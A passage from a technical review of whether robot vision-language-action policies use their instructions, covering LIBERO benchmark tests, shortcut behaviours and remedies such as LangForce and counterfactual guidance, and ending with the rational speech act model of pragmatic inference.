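| Picture 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Picture 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The model fails the set because it scores caption 1 higher for both pictures. But the scores for the correct pairings add up to 1.55 and those for the wrong ones to 1.50, so it would succeed if each picture had to be matched with a different caption. Under this rule, GPT-4.1 scored 91.4%, and a small version of the original SigLIP rose from 10.3% to 67%. Chance also rises, from 16.7% to 50%, so SigLIP's improvement is smaller than it looks.

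The researchers describe GPT-4.1's 91.4% as the first result above human performance. The comparison is unfair to the people, who saw one picture and one caption at a time and did not know the captions came in pairs. Under the original scoring rule, people still scored about 16 points higher than GPT-4.1.

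## Whether robot policies use the instruction

A robot policy has to turn an instruction into movement, while a model that matches captions with pictures only has to produce a score. A policy may succeed without using the instruction, as some navigation agents did in familiar houses. On the most popular test for robot arms, some policies perform almost as well without the instruction as with it.

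### From camera images to movement

The VLAs in these tests start from a pretrained vision-language model. This model divides each camera image into patches and represents every patch, and every word or piece of a word in the instruction, as a vector called a token. In each layer, tokens exchange information through attention, which determines how much each token draws on each of the others. After a few layers, the token for "butter" may carry information about where the butter is, and the image tokens may carry information about the instruction.

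The policy then outputs an action for the arm, usually as seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper. OpenVLA, an open-source policy, divides the range of each number into 256 bins and predicts one bin at a time, much as a language model predicts words. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts the numbers directly, without bins, for eight actions at once.

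π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a separate network for movement, called the action expert. It starts with random numbers and turns them into a sequence of actions in ten steps. At each step, the expert draws on the image and instruction tokens to predict a velocity v, which gives the direction and size of the next change:

new actions = current actions + 0.1 × v

The random numbers don't depend on the instruction, so the words can affect the movement only through v. The robot carries out some or all of the actions, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

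Developers usually train a VLA on a large collection of robot recordings and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks it will face. Both stages reward the network for reproducing the demonstrated movements, whichever input it uses.

### What LIBERO asks of a policy

LIBERO is a collection of 130 simulated tabletop tasks for a single robot arm. Most studies use four suites of ten tasks each, with 50 human demonstrations per task (*RoMAN-Flow*, 2026). The examples below come from *Libra-VLA* (2026).

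| Suite | What changes from task to task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The object that goes in the basket | "Pick up the orange juice and place it in the basket" |
| Spatial | Where the bowl stands | "Pick up the black bowl next to the cookie box" |
| Goal | What to do in one shared scene | "Put the wine bottle on the rack" |
| Long | A series of steps | Put one mug on the left plate and another on the right plate |

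In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain the task remains once the scene is known. This is conditional entropy again, with tasks in place of meanings. It averages 0.88 bits across the four suites, and the Goal suite contributes 0.83 of those bits. Goal's ten tasks share one scene, which leaves about 3.32 bits of uncertainty, and they make up a quarter of all the tasks. In the other suites, a policy can almost always identify the task from the scene alone.

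Even Goal requires very little understanding of language. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that received the task's number on a fixed list instead of the instruction. It succeeded 100% of the time on Object, 99.0% on Spatial, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long. The first three scores are within one percentage point of the best published results, although the team picked the best of several trained versions for each suite. A high score on Goal therefore shows that a policy can tell ten sentences apart, but it isn't evidence that the policy understands more than that.

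### Blank instructions

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested five VLAs with 450 million to 7 billion parameters. They kept the scene the same and changed the instruction. Besides the correct instruction, they tried a blank one, a negated one, one about manner ("Move slowly"), one that named a different object, and one that changed partway through the trial. The table gives success rates with the correct instruction and with a blank one, where they reported both.

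| Policy | Object | Spatial | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 92% → 58% | 98% → 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | – | 97% → 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 98% → 48% | 94% → 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% → 31.6% | 91% → 55% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0% | – | – |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction on Object. Each scene contains several objects, but in the demonstrations the robot always picks up the same one for a given arrangement.

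The low scores on Goal are roughly what guessing would produce. If ten tasks share a scene and each movement completes only one of them, a policy without an instruction can't succeed more than about one time in ten. For the same reason, policies that score high with the instruction must be using it. OpenVLA-OFT could not have reached 98% on Goal from the scene alone. VLAs therefore don't simply ignore language, but the same policy can depend on the instruction in one suite and barely need it in another.

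Grant and colleagues conclude that language becomes necessary only when the scene leaves the task unclear. SmolVLA is an exception. With a blank instruction, it failed all 500 trials on Object, where the scene reveals the task. In a smaller test, it succeeded in 0 of 12 trials with an empty, one-token or irrelevant prompt, and in 11 of 12 with the true instruction. However, a different version of SmolVLA, trained for the MetaWorld benchmark, only dropped from 85% to 82% success on easy tasks when the instruction was blank. The two versions share the same network design, so the design alone can't explain the difference.

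The sample sizes also vary. OpenVLA-OFT's scores with a blank instruction come from 50 trials per suite. The scores for π0.5 and for SmolVLA on Object come from 500, but these trials repeated each task 50 times from a single starting layout, so they are less informative than 500 trials from different layouts would be.

### Told not to do it

When Grant and colleagues put "do not" in front of the instruction, π0.5 still completed the task in 29 of 30 trials (96.7%). In the same experiment, it completed the task in 26 of 30 trials (86.7%) with the ordinary instruction. The difference is only three trials, so there is no reason to think the prohibition made the policy more likely to complete the task.

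The result has at least two explanations. The policy may have identified the task from the scene and ignored the instruction, or it may have treated the familiar words after "do not" as the usual command. Either behaviour would be dangerous outside a simulator. But the test is also rather unfair, because the standard demonstrations always show an arm performing the action named in the instruction, so they give the policy no examples of obeying "do not".

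Guo and colleagues included negation in training, along with sequences ("first do A then do B") and conditions. They assessed whether π0.5 chose the right target or action at each stage, separately from whether it carried out that choice. The policy scored 84.1% on familiar scenes and instructions, 34.0% when the scene changed, and 33.6% when the instruction combined familiar parts in a new way. These scores combine all three kinds of instruction, so they do not show how well the policy handled "not". They suggest that a few demonstrations of logical words are not enough to teach a general rule, much as Hill and colleagues found when they trained an agent on only six negated words.

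The network retains some information about the instruction. Grant and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity. For every VLA, a probe identified with over 99% accuracy which category of prompt the policy had received. However, a blank prompt and "Move slowly" differ so much in length and wording that a probe could separate them even if the network had understood neither.

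### What a blank instruction can't show

A policy has probably never received a blank instruction in training, so one can disrupt it just by being unfamiliar. π0.5's drop to 31.6% on Object could mean that it was relying on the words, or that the missing text disrupted a policy that would otherwise have acted on the scene alone.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, compared other ways of damaging the instruction, including replacing the names of objects with random nouns and replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. The table gives success at the original task.

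| Policy and suite | Original | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| GR00T N1.7, Object | 98.5% | 94.4% | 52.8% |
| π0.5, Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| GR00T N1.7, Goal | 97.5% | 75.2% | 4.0% |

On Object, wrong nouns barely lowered performance, although the noun is the only part of the instruction that distinguishes one task from another. The unrelated sentence lowered it much more, even though it removed no further information about which object to pick up. So a large part of that drop must come from the unfamiliar wording.

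More surprisingly, π0.5 still succeeded 81.5% of the time on Goal when the nouns were wrong. The rest of the sentence may often have been enough to identify the task, because "push the … to the front of the …" is easy to tell from "put the … on the …". A policy that treats each sentence as a label for a task can recognise the label from the remaining words.

A counterfactual instruction avoids most of these problems. It is an ordinary sentence that asks for a different task the robot could do in the same scene. Jiang, Cao and colleagues named a different object within the robot arm's view and reach, and recorded which object the arm approached.

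| Policy | Approached the requested object | Approached the scene's usual target |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Two policies that also learn to predict future video frames did no better in simulation. All the objects had been targets in training, so the failures can't be due to unfamiliar words.

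### Rewritten instructions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewords instructions without changing their meaning. The benchmark has 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks. Most change something physical, such as the camera angle or the lighting, but in 1,537 of them a language model rewrote the instruction. Some rewrites add irrelevant remarks, and others replace a name with a description, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate.

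In the team's initial tests of ten policies, rewriting the instructions lowered success by an average of 25 percentage points, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 81.5%, and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, from 94.2% to 61.0%. A small drop can mean that the policy understood the new wording or that it never needed the instruction. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a later system scored 83.9% on the rewritten instructions, and rightly warns against taking such results as proof of understanding.

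Fei and colleagues therefore also changed the requested object, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually still picked up the original object. They report that with a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept nearly all its success on Object and dropped significantly only on Long. That is hard to reconcile with the 12% that Grant and colleagues measured on Goal. It is also hard to reconcile with the design of Goal, where ten tasks share a scene, so the scene shouldn't reveal which task the speaker wants. The combined evidence doesn't justify the conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely.

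*CogACT2* (2026) describes a related benchmark, LIBERO-Pro, that separates the two kinds of change. One part paraphrases the instruction, and another changes the target or the goal to test whether the policy follows the request or repeats a memorised behaviour. A policy that ignores the instruction could get a perfect score on the first part but should fail the second.

In *RoboFollow*, a policy needs the instruction to know which task to do. The benchmark has 75 tasks but only six starting scenes, so 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task remain once the scene is known. In scenes where the instruction specifies which of several similar objects to use, such as the one on the left, π0.5 scored 99.1% for choosing correctly with the instruction and 16.0% with a blank one. But when Guo and colleagues swapped the objects' positions and kept the instruction the same, π0.5's score fell to 45.5%,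 and π0's fell from 98.2% to zero. Both policies had used the instruction to choose a movement, and often kept to that movement when the new positions required a different one.

### Reaching for where the object used to be

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes policies that follow the scene from policies that link a word to a remembered place. Suppose the soup was always on the left in demonstrations of picking up soup, and the butter was always on the right in demonstrations of picking up butter. The arm is then given a soup scene, with the soup on the left and the butter at the back, and instructed to pick up the butter. A policy that follows the scene will go left, while one that has linked "butter" to a remembered place will go right. The arm must go to the back to succeed.

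The team ran this kind of test on five Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. The table shows how many trials ended at each place. The few others ended elsewhere.

| Policy | Trials | The scene's usual target | The requested object's old place | The requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
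| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first three policies mostly took what Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. The π policies mostly took an instruction shortcut, so they responded to the words but went to the wrong place because of them.

SmolVLA's row shows that testing with a blank instruction can be misleading. The model failed completely on Object without an instruction, which suggested that it depended heavily on the words. Here it received a proper instruction, but the object named in it had little effect on the model's behavior. SmolVLA may need text that looks like a familiar command while making little use of the content, although the two teams may have tested different trained versions.

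The results for π0.5 also seem to conflict with those of Jiang, Cao and colleagues, who found that it usually approached the scene's original target. The layout of the Object suite may explain part of the difference. In the demonstrations, its targets stand at one of only two positions, so the original target is often exactly where the newly requested object stood when it was the target. An arm that goes there could be taking either shortcut. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of objects for which these positions differ. The teams may also have fine-tuned π0.5 differently.

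In a second test, Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction unchanged. Five of the policies closed the gripper at the requested object's original position in 796 of 800 trials and never on the moved object. π0.5 went to the original position in 121 of 200 trials and found the moved object in 42.

### Two routes from the words to the arm

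π0.5 might have failed because it could not find the moved object in the image. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the tokens of the object's name attended to different parts of the picture. In π0.5, attention to the moved object was 6.4 times the average for the image, so attention followed the object even though the arm usually didn't. In π0, it was slightly below average.

Attention alone doesn't prove that the information affects the arm, so the team also blocked parts of the network. In π0.5, the instruction can reach the action expert by two routes. The action tokens can attend to the instruction directly, or they can get it from the image tokens, which combine it with information about what is in the picture. The table shows how often the gripper first closed on the moved object in 200 trials. This stricter count leaves out cases where the object stood at a place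 the policy might have memorized from another task.

| Routes left open | Closed on the moved object |
|---|---|
| Both | 29 |
| Direct route only | 0 |
| Route through the image only | 64 |
| Neither | 4 |

The route through the image guides the arm towards the object, while the direct route guides it back to the remembered place. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials even without the direct route. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary tests can't reveal the conflict.

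This suggested a correction that needs no further training. If v_image is the part of the velocity that depends on the route through the image, and v_direct the part that depends on the direct route, the corrected velocity is

v + 5 × v_image − v_direct

Across all ten Object tasks with moved targets, the correction raised π0.5's success from 16.6% to 40.8%, and it lowered success on the original tasks by only 1.5 percentage points. It did not help with the barbecue sauce, which the network could barely find by name. The improvement for other objects shows that the policy already had the skill to pick them up in new places and that the remembered movement had been interfering with it.

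Grant and colleagues found further evidence of such remembered movements. They recorded the action expert's internal activity during one task and copied it into π0.5 during another. By their measure, the arm's movements then resembled those of the first task rather than the second 99.6% of the time. A random pattern of the same strength had no such effect. In trials with a real arm, they also moved the first task's object by 10 to 15 cm. With the copied activity, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials and missed the object.

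Without the copied activity, though, the same arm went to the object's new position. π0.5 also copes well with small changes in a target's position in simulation. Zhang and colleagues found that it reached every target moved by less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved by 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those moved further. It can adjust a remembered movement to fit the camera image, but often can't replace that movement with a different one.

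### Why neither shortcut is grounding

Grounding would link the word "butter" to the butter itself. A policy that takes the scene shortcut makes the same movement whether the speaker says "soup" or "butter", so in those scenes neither word affects what it does. A policy that takes the instruction shortcut links "butter" to a spot on the table, and the arm still moves to that spot when the butter has been taken away.

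Quine's problem arises here too. The butter was in the same place in every demonstration that named it. A learner that mapped "butter" to "whatever is on the right" would have made no mistakes in training, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not have corrected it.

The shortcuts also differ from using context to work out what words mean. The helper who hears "the small one" uses both the words and the saucepans in view. OpenVLA-OFT acted on the scene regardless of the words in the soup-and-butter test, and π0 acted on the words without checking where the object was. π0.5 links some names to objects in the image, but that link often doesn't control the arm.

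### Larger robot models

The five VLAs that Grant and colleagues tested were all small by current standards and fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks. Their failures might come from their size, from the fine-tuning, or from something that larger models share.

Size alone doesn't seem to help within this range. OpenVLA-OFT, the largest of the five, was the least affected by a blank instruction on Object. A better vision-language model isn't enough by itself either. Guo and colleagues asked 20 questions about the objects in one of their scenes. The vision-language model inside the fine-tuned π0.5 answered three correctly, and a newer one, Qwen3-VL, answered 19. But a policy they built on Qwen3-VL scored only 6.3% for choosing the right target or action when the objects' positions were swapped, compared with 75.7% for π0.5. The two policies also differed in other ways, including how they generated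 movements and how much robot training they had received, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vision-language model.

The fine-tuning data is a more likely cause, because if each scene has only one task, a network of any size can identify the task without using the instruction. The variety of the data seems to matter more than the amount. Grant and colleagues found that copied activity controlled π0.5 just as strongly when they cut the fine-tuning data to a tenth, but they expect more varied data to weaken the effect.

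Training before fine-tuning also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5's attention could already follow a moved object before the policy saw any LIBERO demonstrations, while π0's could not. Both policies started from the same vision-language model and later learned from the same LIBERO demonstrations. Robot training had therefore preserved the link between names and objects in π0.5 but damaged it in π0, so a larger model with broader training could plausibly keep more of that link.

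π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in 2026, is the best candidate mentioned in these studies for a policy that uses its instruction. According to Guo and colleagues, its developers trained it with more diverse data and richer context, and report that it follows instructions better. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Grant and colleagues tested it. The failures of fine-tuned π0.5 are therefore only weak evidence about how the released π0.7 uses an instruction, but they are stronger evidence about what could happen if someone fine-tuned it on 50 demonstrations of one task in one scene.

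## Training robot policies to depend on the instruction

When each scene has only one task, ordinary training does not require a policy to use the instruction. Some researchers change the demonstrations so that the instruction is needed. Others keep the demonstrations and change the training objective, or adjust a trained policy's actions while the robot is running.

### Adding a second task

Suppose a developer has 50 demonstrations of picking up the soup from a table where the soup is always on the left and the butter is always on the right. A policy can learn to do this from the image alone, without using the instruction. If the developer adds demonstrations of picking up the butter from the same table, a policy that ignores the instruction has to guess which object to pick up.

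| Soup demonstrations | Butter demonstrations | Information the instruction adds | Best success without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 bits | 100% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.14 bits | 98% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.65 bits | 83% |
| 50 | 50 | 1 bit | 50% |
| 25 | 25 | 1 bit | 50% |

The third column also shows the extra training penalty for ignoring the instruction, so a single butter demonstration does little to discourage a policy from ignoring it. Splitting the original 50 demonstrations evenly between the two tasks raises the penalty to a full bit without any extra recording, but leaves fewer examples per task.

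A policy could still succeed by linking "soup" to the left and "butter" to the right. To prevent this, the developer also needs a layout with the objects swapped. The table shows where the arm should go.

| | Soup left, butter right | Butter left, soup right |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the soup" | Left | Right |
| "Pick up the butter" | Right | Left |

The words alone predict the direction if the demonstrations cover only the first column, and the picture alone predicts it if they cover only the first row. When all four cells are equally common, neither helps by itself, so the policy has to combine them.

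### New instructions for old recordings

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs one picture with several instructions without new recordings. For example, a recording might show a robot turning right toward a hallway. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large vision-language model, receives the picture from just before the turn and generates something else the robot could have done, such as going toward a door, along with a simple command, "turn left". A second policy, trained only on simple commands, then generates the next few movements from that command. The same picture now appears in the training data with two instructions and two different movements.

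The team added 86,000 of these alternative movements to a navigation dataset and 500,000 to a robot-arm dataset. In real-world tests, success roughly doubled on both kinds of task. The arm improved only when the scene contained distractors, which suggests that the arm learned from the added data to use its instruction rather than to grasp better.

The improvement came even though human judges considered only about 70% of the alternative instructions correct. If every error had swapped "soup" and "butter", the instruction in the balanced example would have carried only 0.12 bits instead of 1. The actual errors were often less damaging. In some, the movement fitted the instruction but would probably end in a collision.

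The method adds no images of where the new movements lead, which may be why the navigation policy often failed to resume its task after avoiding a person who walked in front of it. Glossop and colleagues also suspect that the policy reacted too slowly.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) did the reverse. They kept the instruction and changed the scene. In simulation, they mirrored a scene, replayed the mirrored movement and kept the demonstrations that succeeded. They then trained π0.5 on this data, processing each original demonstration together with its mirrored counterpart. Its average success rate rose from 36% to 59% when objects were swapped, but only from 21% to 28% when the request was changed.

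They also tested a real arm, always training it on 400 demonstrations. When all the demonstrations used one layout, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. With the demonstrations spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 30, and the paired procedure raised this to 35.

Variety in the training data helps only if the policy can detect what changed. Mirroring scenes from front to back changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The policy also learned to follow only the parts of the instruction that varied in the training data. Given a new destination, it wrongly completed the old placement in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29 of 30. But it still picked up the bowl when the instruction named a different object, because every instruction in that suite had mentioned the bowl.

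### When the task becomes obvious halfway through

An instruction can be informative at the start of a task and redundant later. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) trained policies to put one of four coloured cubes on one of four coloured plates, but demonstrated only the four combinations with matching colours. The instruction initially carries two bits of information, but once the blue cube is in the gripper, the policy can tell from the image that the cube goes on the blue plate.

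After standard fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded every time with matching colours and 8.4% of the time with the 12 other combinations. In one example on a real robot, it picked up the blue cube as instructed and then put it on the blue plate instead of the green one.

The team's remedy, CRAFT, pairs the picture of the blue cube with an instruction to use the green plate. No demonstration shows the right movement for that pair, but other demonstrations show the robot putting the green cube on the green plate. CRAFT makes the policy represent the current skill separately from the camera images. It combines the skill vector from the new pair with the visual vector from a green-cube demonstration, then trains the policy to predict the movement in that demonstration. This teaches the policy that the new instruction requires the same skill as the demonstration.

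Success on combinations absent from the demonstrations rose to 84.2% in simulation, and from 9 to 43 of 60 trials on the real robot. The method assumes that the order of operations is fixed and that the demonstrations include every separate skill, so it can't teach the robot new skills.

### LangForce

Lian and colleagues kept the existing demonstrations and changed the training objective. They first trained a policy on pictures alone and tested it on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with instructions. The first policy had never been trained with instructions, so its score does not reflect the effect of suddenly removing them.

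The policy with instructions may still have used them, even though the two averages were similar. It moved objects from a plate to a bowl 60% of the time, against 26% for the policy without instructions, but put a bottle in a cabinet 46% of the time, against 70%. On LIBERO's Goal suite, where ten tasks share a scene, the policy without instructions scored 9.8%, against 97.4% for the policy with them.

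LangForce is based on Bayes' rule. If v is the picture, ℓ the instruction and a the action, then

π(a|v,ℓ) = p(a|v) × p(ℓ|a,v) / p(ℓ|v)

The first factor is the probability of the action given the picture alone. The fraction measures how much more likely the instruction becomes once the action is known. On a table where soup and butter are equally common targets, "butter" has a probability of 1/2 before the arm moves and 1 once the arm reaches for the butter, so the fraction is 2. On a table where the target is always soup, the fraction is 1, and the policy reduces to p(a|v).

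LangForce aims to increase the logarithm of the fraction:

R = log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v)

It adds 64 tokens that collect information for the network that produces movements. During training, the model processes each example twice. In one pass, the tokens come before the instruction and can draw only on the picture. In the other, they come after it and can draw on both. The total loss is

0.7 × action error with words + 0.3 × action error without words − 0.1 × R

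The program only loosely approximates the formula for R. It represents the action with the 64 tokens from the first pass, which are computed from the picture alone, so they can't contain information about the instruction that the picture lacks. Training also treats the subtracted term as a constant. The method may therefore work for a different reason than the formula suggests.

After training on recordings of real robots, the method raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look quite different from those recordings. The extra tokens accounted for 2.3 percentage points of the gain, the two passes for 3.8 and the R term for 5.2. But the four test tasks use different objects, so the policy can largely infer what to do from the scene, and the improvement could partly reflect better handling of unfamiliar images.

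A test with a real robot arm is better evidence that the policy used the words. The team recorded demonstrations for four vegetables in the same scene, and LangForce picked and placed the right one in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary policy. Because the demonstrations already covered four tasks in one scene, this doesn't show that LangForce can compensate for data with only one task per scene. Guo and colleagues found only marginal changes when they tried LangForce in their scenes with many possible tasks. They think it strengthens the statistical link between sentences and movements without teaching the policy how the parts of a sentence combine.

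### Making visual cues unreliable

A scene can also reveal the task through unrelated details. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two tasks, each recorded from a different camera angle, then swapped the angles. When the angles differed most, π0 went for the wrong bowl in 99% of trials.

To find where the error arose, the team compared the network's internal activity in a swapped trial with its average activity for each original task. If d_task is the distance to the average for the instructed task, d_cue the distance to the average for the task that matches the camera angle, and D the distance between the two averages, then

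action margin = (d_task − d_cue) / D

A positive margin means the activity is closer to the pattern for the wrong task. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, policies with higher margins generally took the shortcut more often.

The researchers then stopped the action tokens from attending to the image, one layer at a time. In the three models they examined, the image pushed the activity toward the wrong task in early layers. Later layers sometimes used the instruction to correct this, most effectively in SmolVLA. Models trained on the same demonstrations differed widely, so the data was not the only cause. Using a vision-language model with higher scores on general benchmarks didn't prevent the shortcut.

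Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a classifier that predicts the task from the image tokens. Training improves the classifier while changing the vision part of the policy to make the task harder to predict. The table shows results averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Success with swapped angles | Attempts at the wrong task | Success with original angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
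| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Before scrubbing, SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task but still rarely succeeded, so avoiding the shortcut isn't enough to succeed. For π0.5, scrubbing failed in one of the three runs, where the policy still attempted the wrong task about 90% of the time.

Scrubbing did not remove the visual cue, because a simple classifier could still identify the task from the image tokens after training. Gerigk and colleagues think the cue kept changing during training, so the instruction was a more reliable signal for the policy to learn from. They also tried penalising attention to the image directly, but π0 still attempted the wrong task 68% of the time.

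The scores are probably somewhat optimistic because the team chose the scrubbing strength partly by its results with swapped cues. The method also needs a task label for every demonstration, and the experiments covered only two tasks at a time. Suppressing the misleading details without damaging useful ones might be harder in scenes with more tasks.

### Amplifying the instruction's effect

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) adjusted policies after training. To test the policies, they built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 tasks that pair new instructions with familiar LIBERO scenes. Familiar objects strongly distracted the policies. When the team removed the object that the policy had learned to pick up in each scene, average success on the same new instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

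Their method, counterfactual action guidance, predicts one action with the instruction and another without it, and exaggerates the difference:

guided action = action without words + ω × (action with words − action without words)

A weight ω of 1 gives the ordinary action. Suppose the policy would move the hand 4 cm left without the instruction and 2 cm left with it. A weight of 1.5 moves the hand 1 cm left, and a weight of 3 moves it 2 cm right. The team used 1.5 for π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which responded less to the instruction.

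The prediction without words can come from the same policy with a blank instruction or from a separate policy trained only on pictures. The table gives π0.5's average results on LIBERO-CF.

| Version | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the familiar task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Guidance with a blank instruction | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
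| Guidance with a separate policy | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

Guidance with the separate policy made the familiar task 24.7 points less common, but raised success at the requested task by only 8.5 points. As Fang and colleagues acknowledge, guidance can't supply a skill the policy lacks.

The benefit also varies between policies. Yang and colleagues tried guidance with a separate policy on their undemonstrated cube-and-plate combinations. π0.5 reached 66.5%, compared with at most 46.3% under ordinary fine-tuning, but π0 reached only 6.8% and GR00T N1.7 4.9%. Increasing the guidance weight does not reliably help. In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026), raising it from 1.5 to 2 lowered five of π0.5's six reported scores.

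Guidance has a further problem in scenes with many possible tasks. Without an instruction, the policy may predict actions for any of them, so the difference between its predictions with and without the instruction depends partly on which task those actions happen to fit. Guo and colleagues report that this noise can obscure the effect of the instruction. The prediction without an instruction is much more stable in a scene with one familiar task.

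### When the object has moved

Amplifying the instruction can make a policy worse at reaching the named object. When Zhang and colleagues applied Fang's method to π0.5, using blank instructions, the average rate of reaching moved objects fell from 62.6% to 61.1%, and success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. The policy reached the soup in only 5 of 50 trials, down from 21. The gripper usually closed on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been.

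The word "soup" helps the policy find the soup but also biases it toward the soup's old location. A blank instruction removes both effects, so guidance amplifies both. Zhang and colleagues' own correction treats the two effects separately. It raised the average rate of reaching moved objects to 76.5%, with little loss on the original tasks.

A policy can therefore get better at following new requests without getting better at finding moved objects. In the same tests, the policy from *APT* (2026) reached the right object more often than π0.5 when the request changed (50.1% vs. 44.6%), but less often when the object moved (54.9% vs. 62.6%).

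Another option is to use a separate vision module, rather than the policy, to locate the named object. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* describes a system that does this and uses geometry to guide the arm. π0.5 completed 87.5% of new task combinations with the system and 39% without it. The system needs a depth camera and a list of the object categories it may encounter.

### Comparing the remedies

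The remedies differ in when they require resources. Changing the data or the objective takes more resources before deployment but adds little or no computation when the robot runs.

| Remedy | Cost before deployment | Cost while running | Main problem left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled recordings | A large vision-language model and a policy for simple commands | None | No pictures of where the new movements lead |
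| New layouts | Replaying demonstrations in simulation, or recording them | None | Distinctions the layouts don't vary |
| LangForce | A second pass for each training example | None from the second pass | Little benefit in scenes with many tasks |
| Task scrubbing | Task labels and tuning for each model | At most a small added layer | Some training runs keep the shortcut |
| Guidance with a blank instruction | None | About 1.6 times the delay | Remembered places and missing skills |
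| Guidance with a separate policy | One to three hours of training on eight H100 processors | About 1.7 times the delay and twice the memory | Missing skills |

Guidance is the easiest method to add to a finished policy, but a few well-chosen demonstrations can help more. In a test with a real robot arm, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each familiar task and up to two of each alternative. They then tested it on four alternative tasks, with ten trials of each.

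| Demonstrations of each alternative | Without guidance | With guidance from a separate policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations of each alternative helped much more than guidance alone, and using both worked best. Lian and colleagues likewise see recording more ambiguous scenes as the long-term solution, and LangForce as a way to get more out of existing data.

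## Inferring the goal behind an ambiguous instruction, or asking

A robot that uses its instruction to choose an object can still pick up the wrong one if the words fit several. A person would consider why the speaker chose those words and what she was doing when she said them. Researchers have built models of this reasoning, called pragmatic inference, that assign a probability to each possible meaning. If no meaning is likely enough, the robot can ask the speaker what she meant.

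### A listener who reasons about the speaker

The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published the best-known of these models, the rational speech act model, in 2012. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants the listener to pick one of them and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", and she says "blue".

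Taken literally, "blue" fits the square and the circle equally well. But a speaker who wanted the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. The fact that she didn't is evidence for the square. The model captures this in three steps, where *s* is an object, *u* is a word and ∝ means "after scaling so that the probabilities add up to one":

- literal listener: L₀(s|u) = 1 / (number of objects that u fits) if u is true of s, and 0 otherwise
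- speaker: S₁(u|s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s|u) − cost(u)])
- pragmatic listener: L₁(s|u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u|s)

P(s) is how likely the speaker was to mean the object before she said anything, and only the pragmatic listener takes it into account. α is how strongly the speaker prefers informative words. In the example, all three objects are equally likely, words carry no penalty and α is 1. If the speaker wants the blue circle, "blue" gives a literal listener a 1/2 chance of finding it and "circle" gives a chance of 1, so she is twice as likely to say "circle". The table gives the probability of each word for each object.

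| Object she wants | "blue" | "square" | "circle" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

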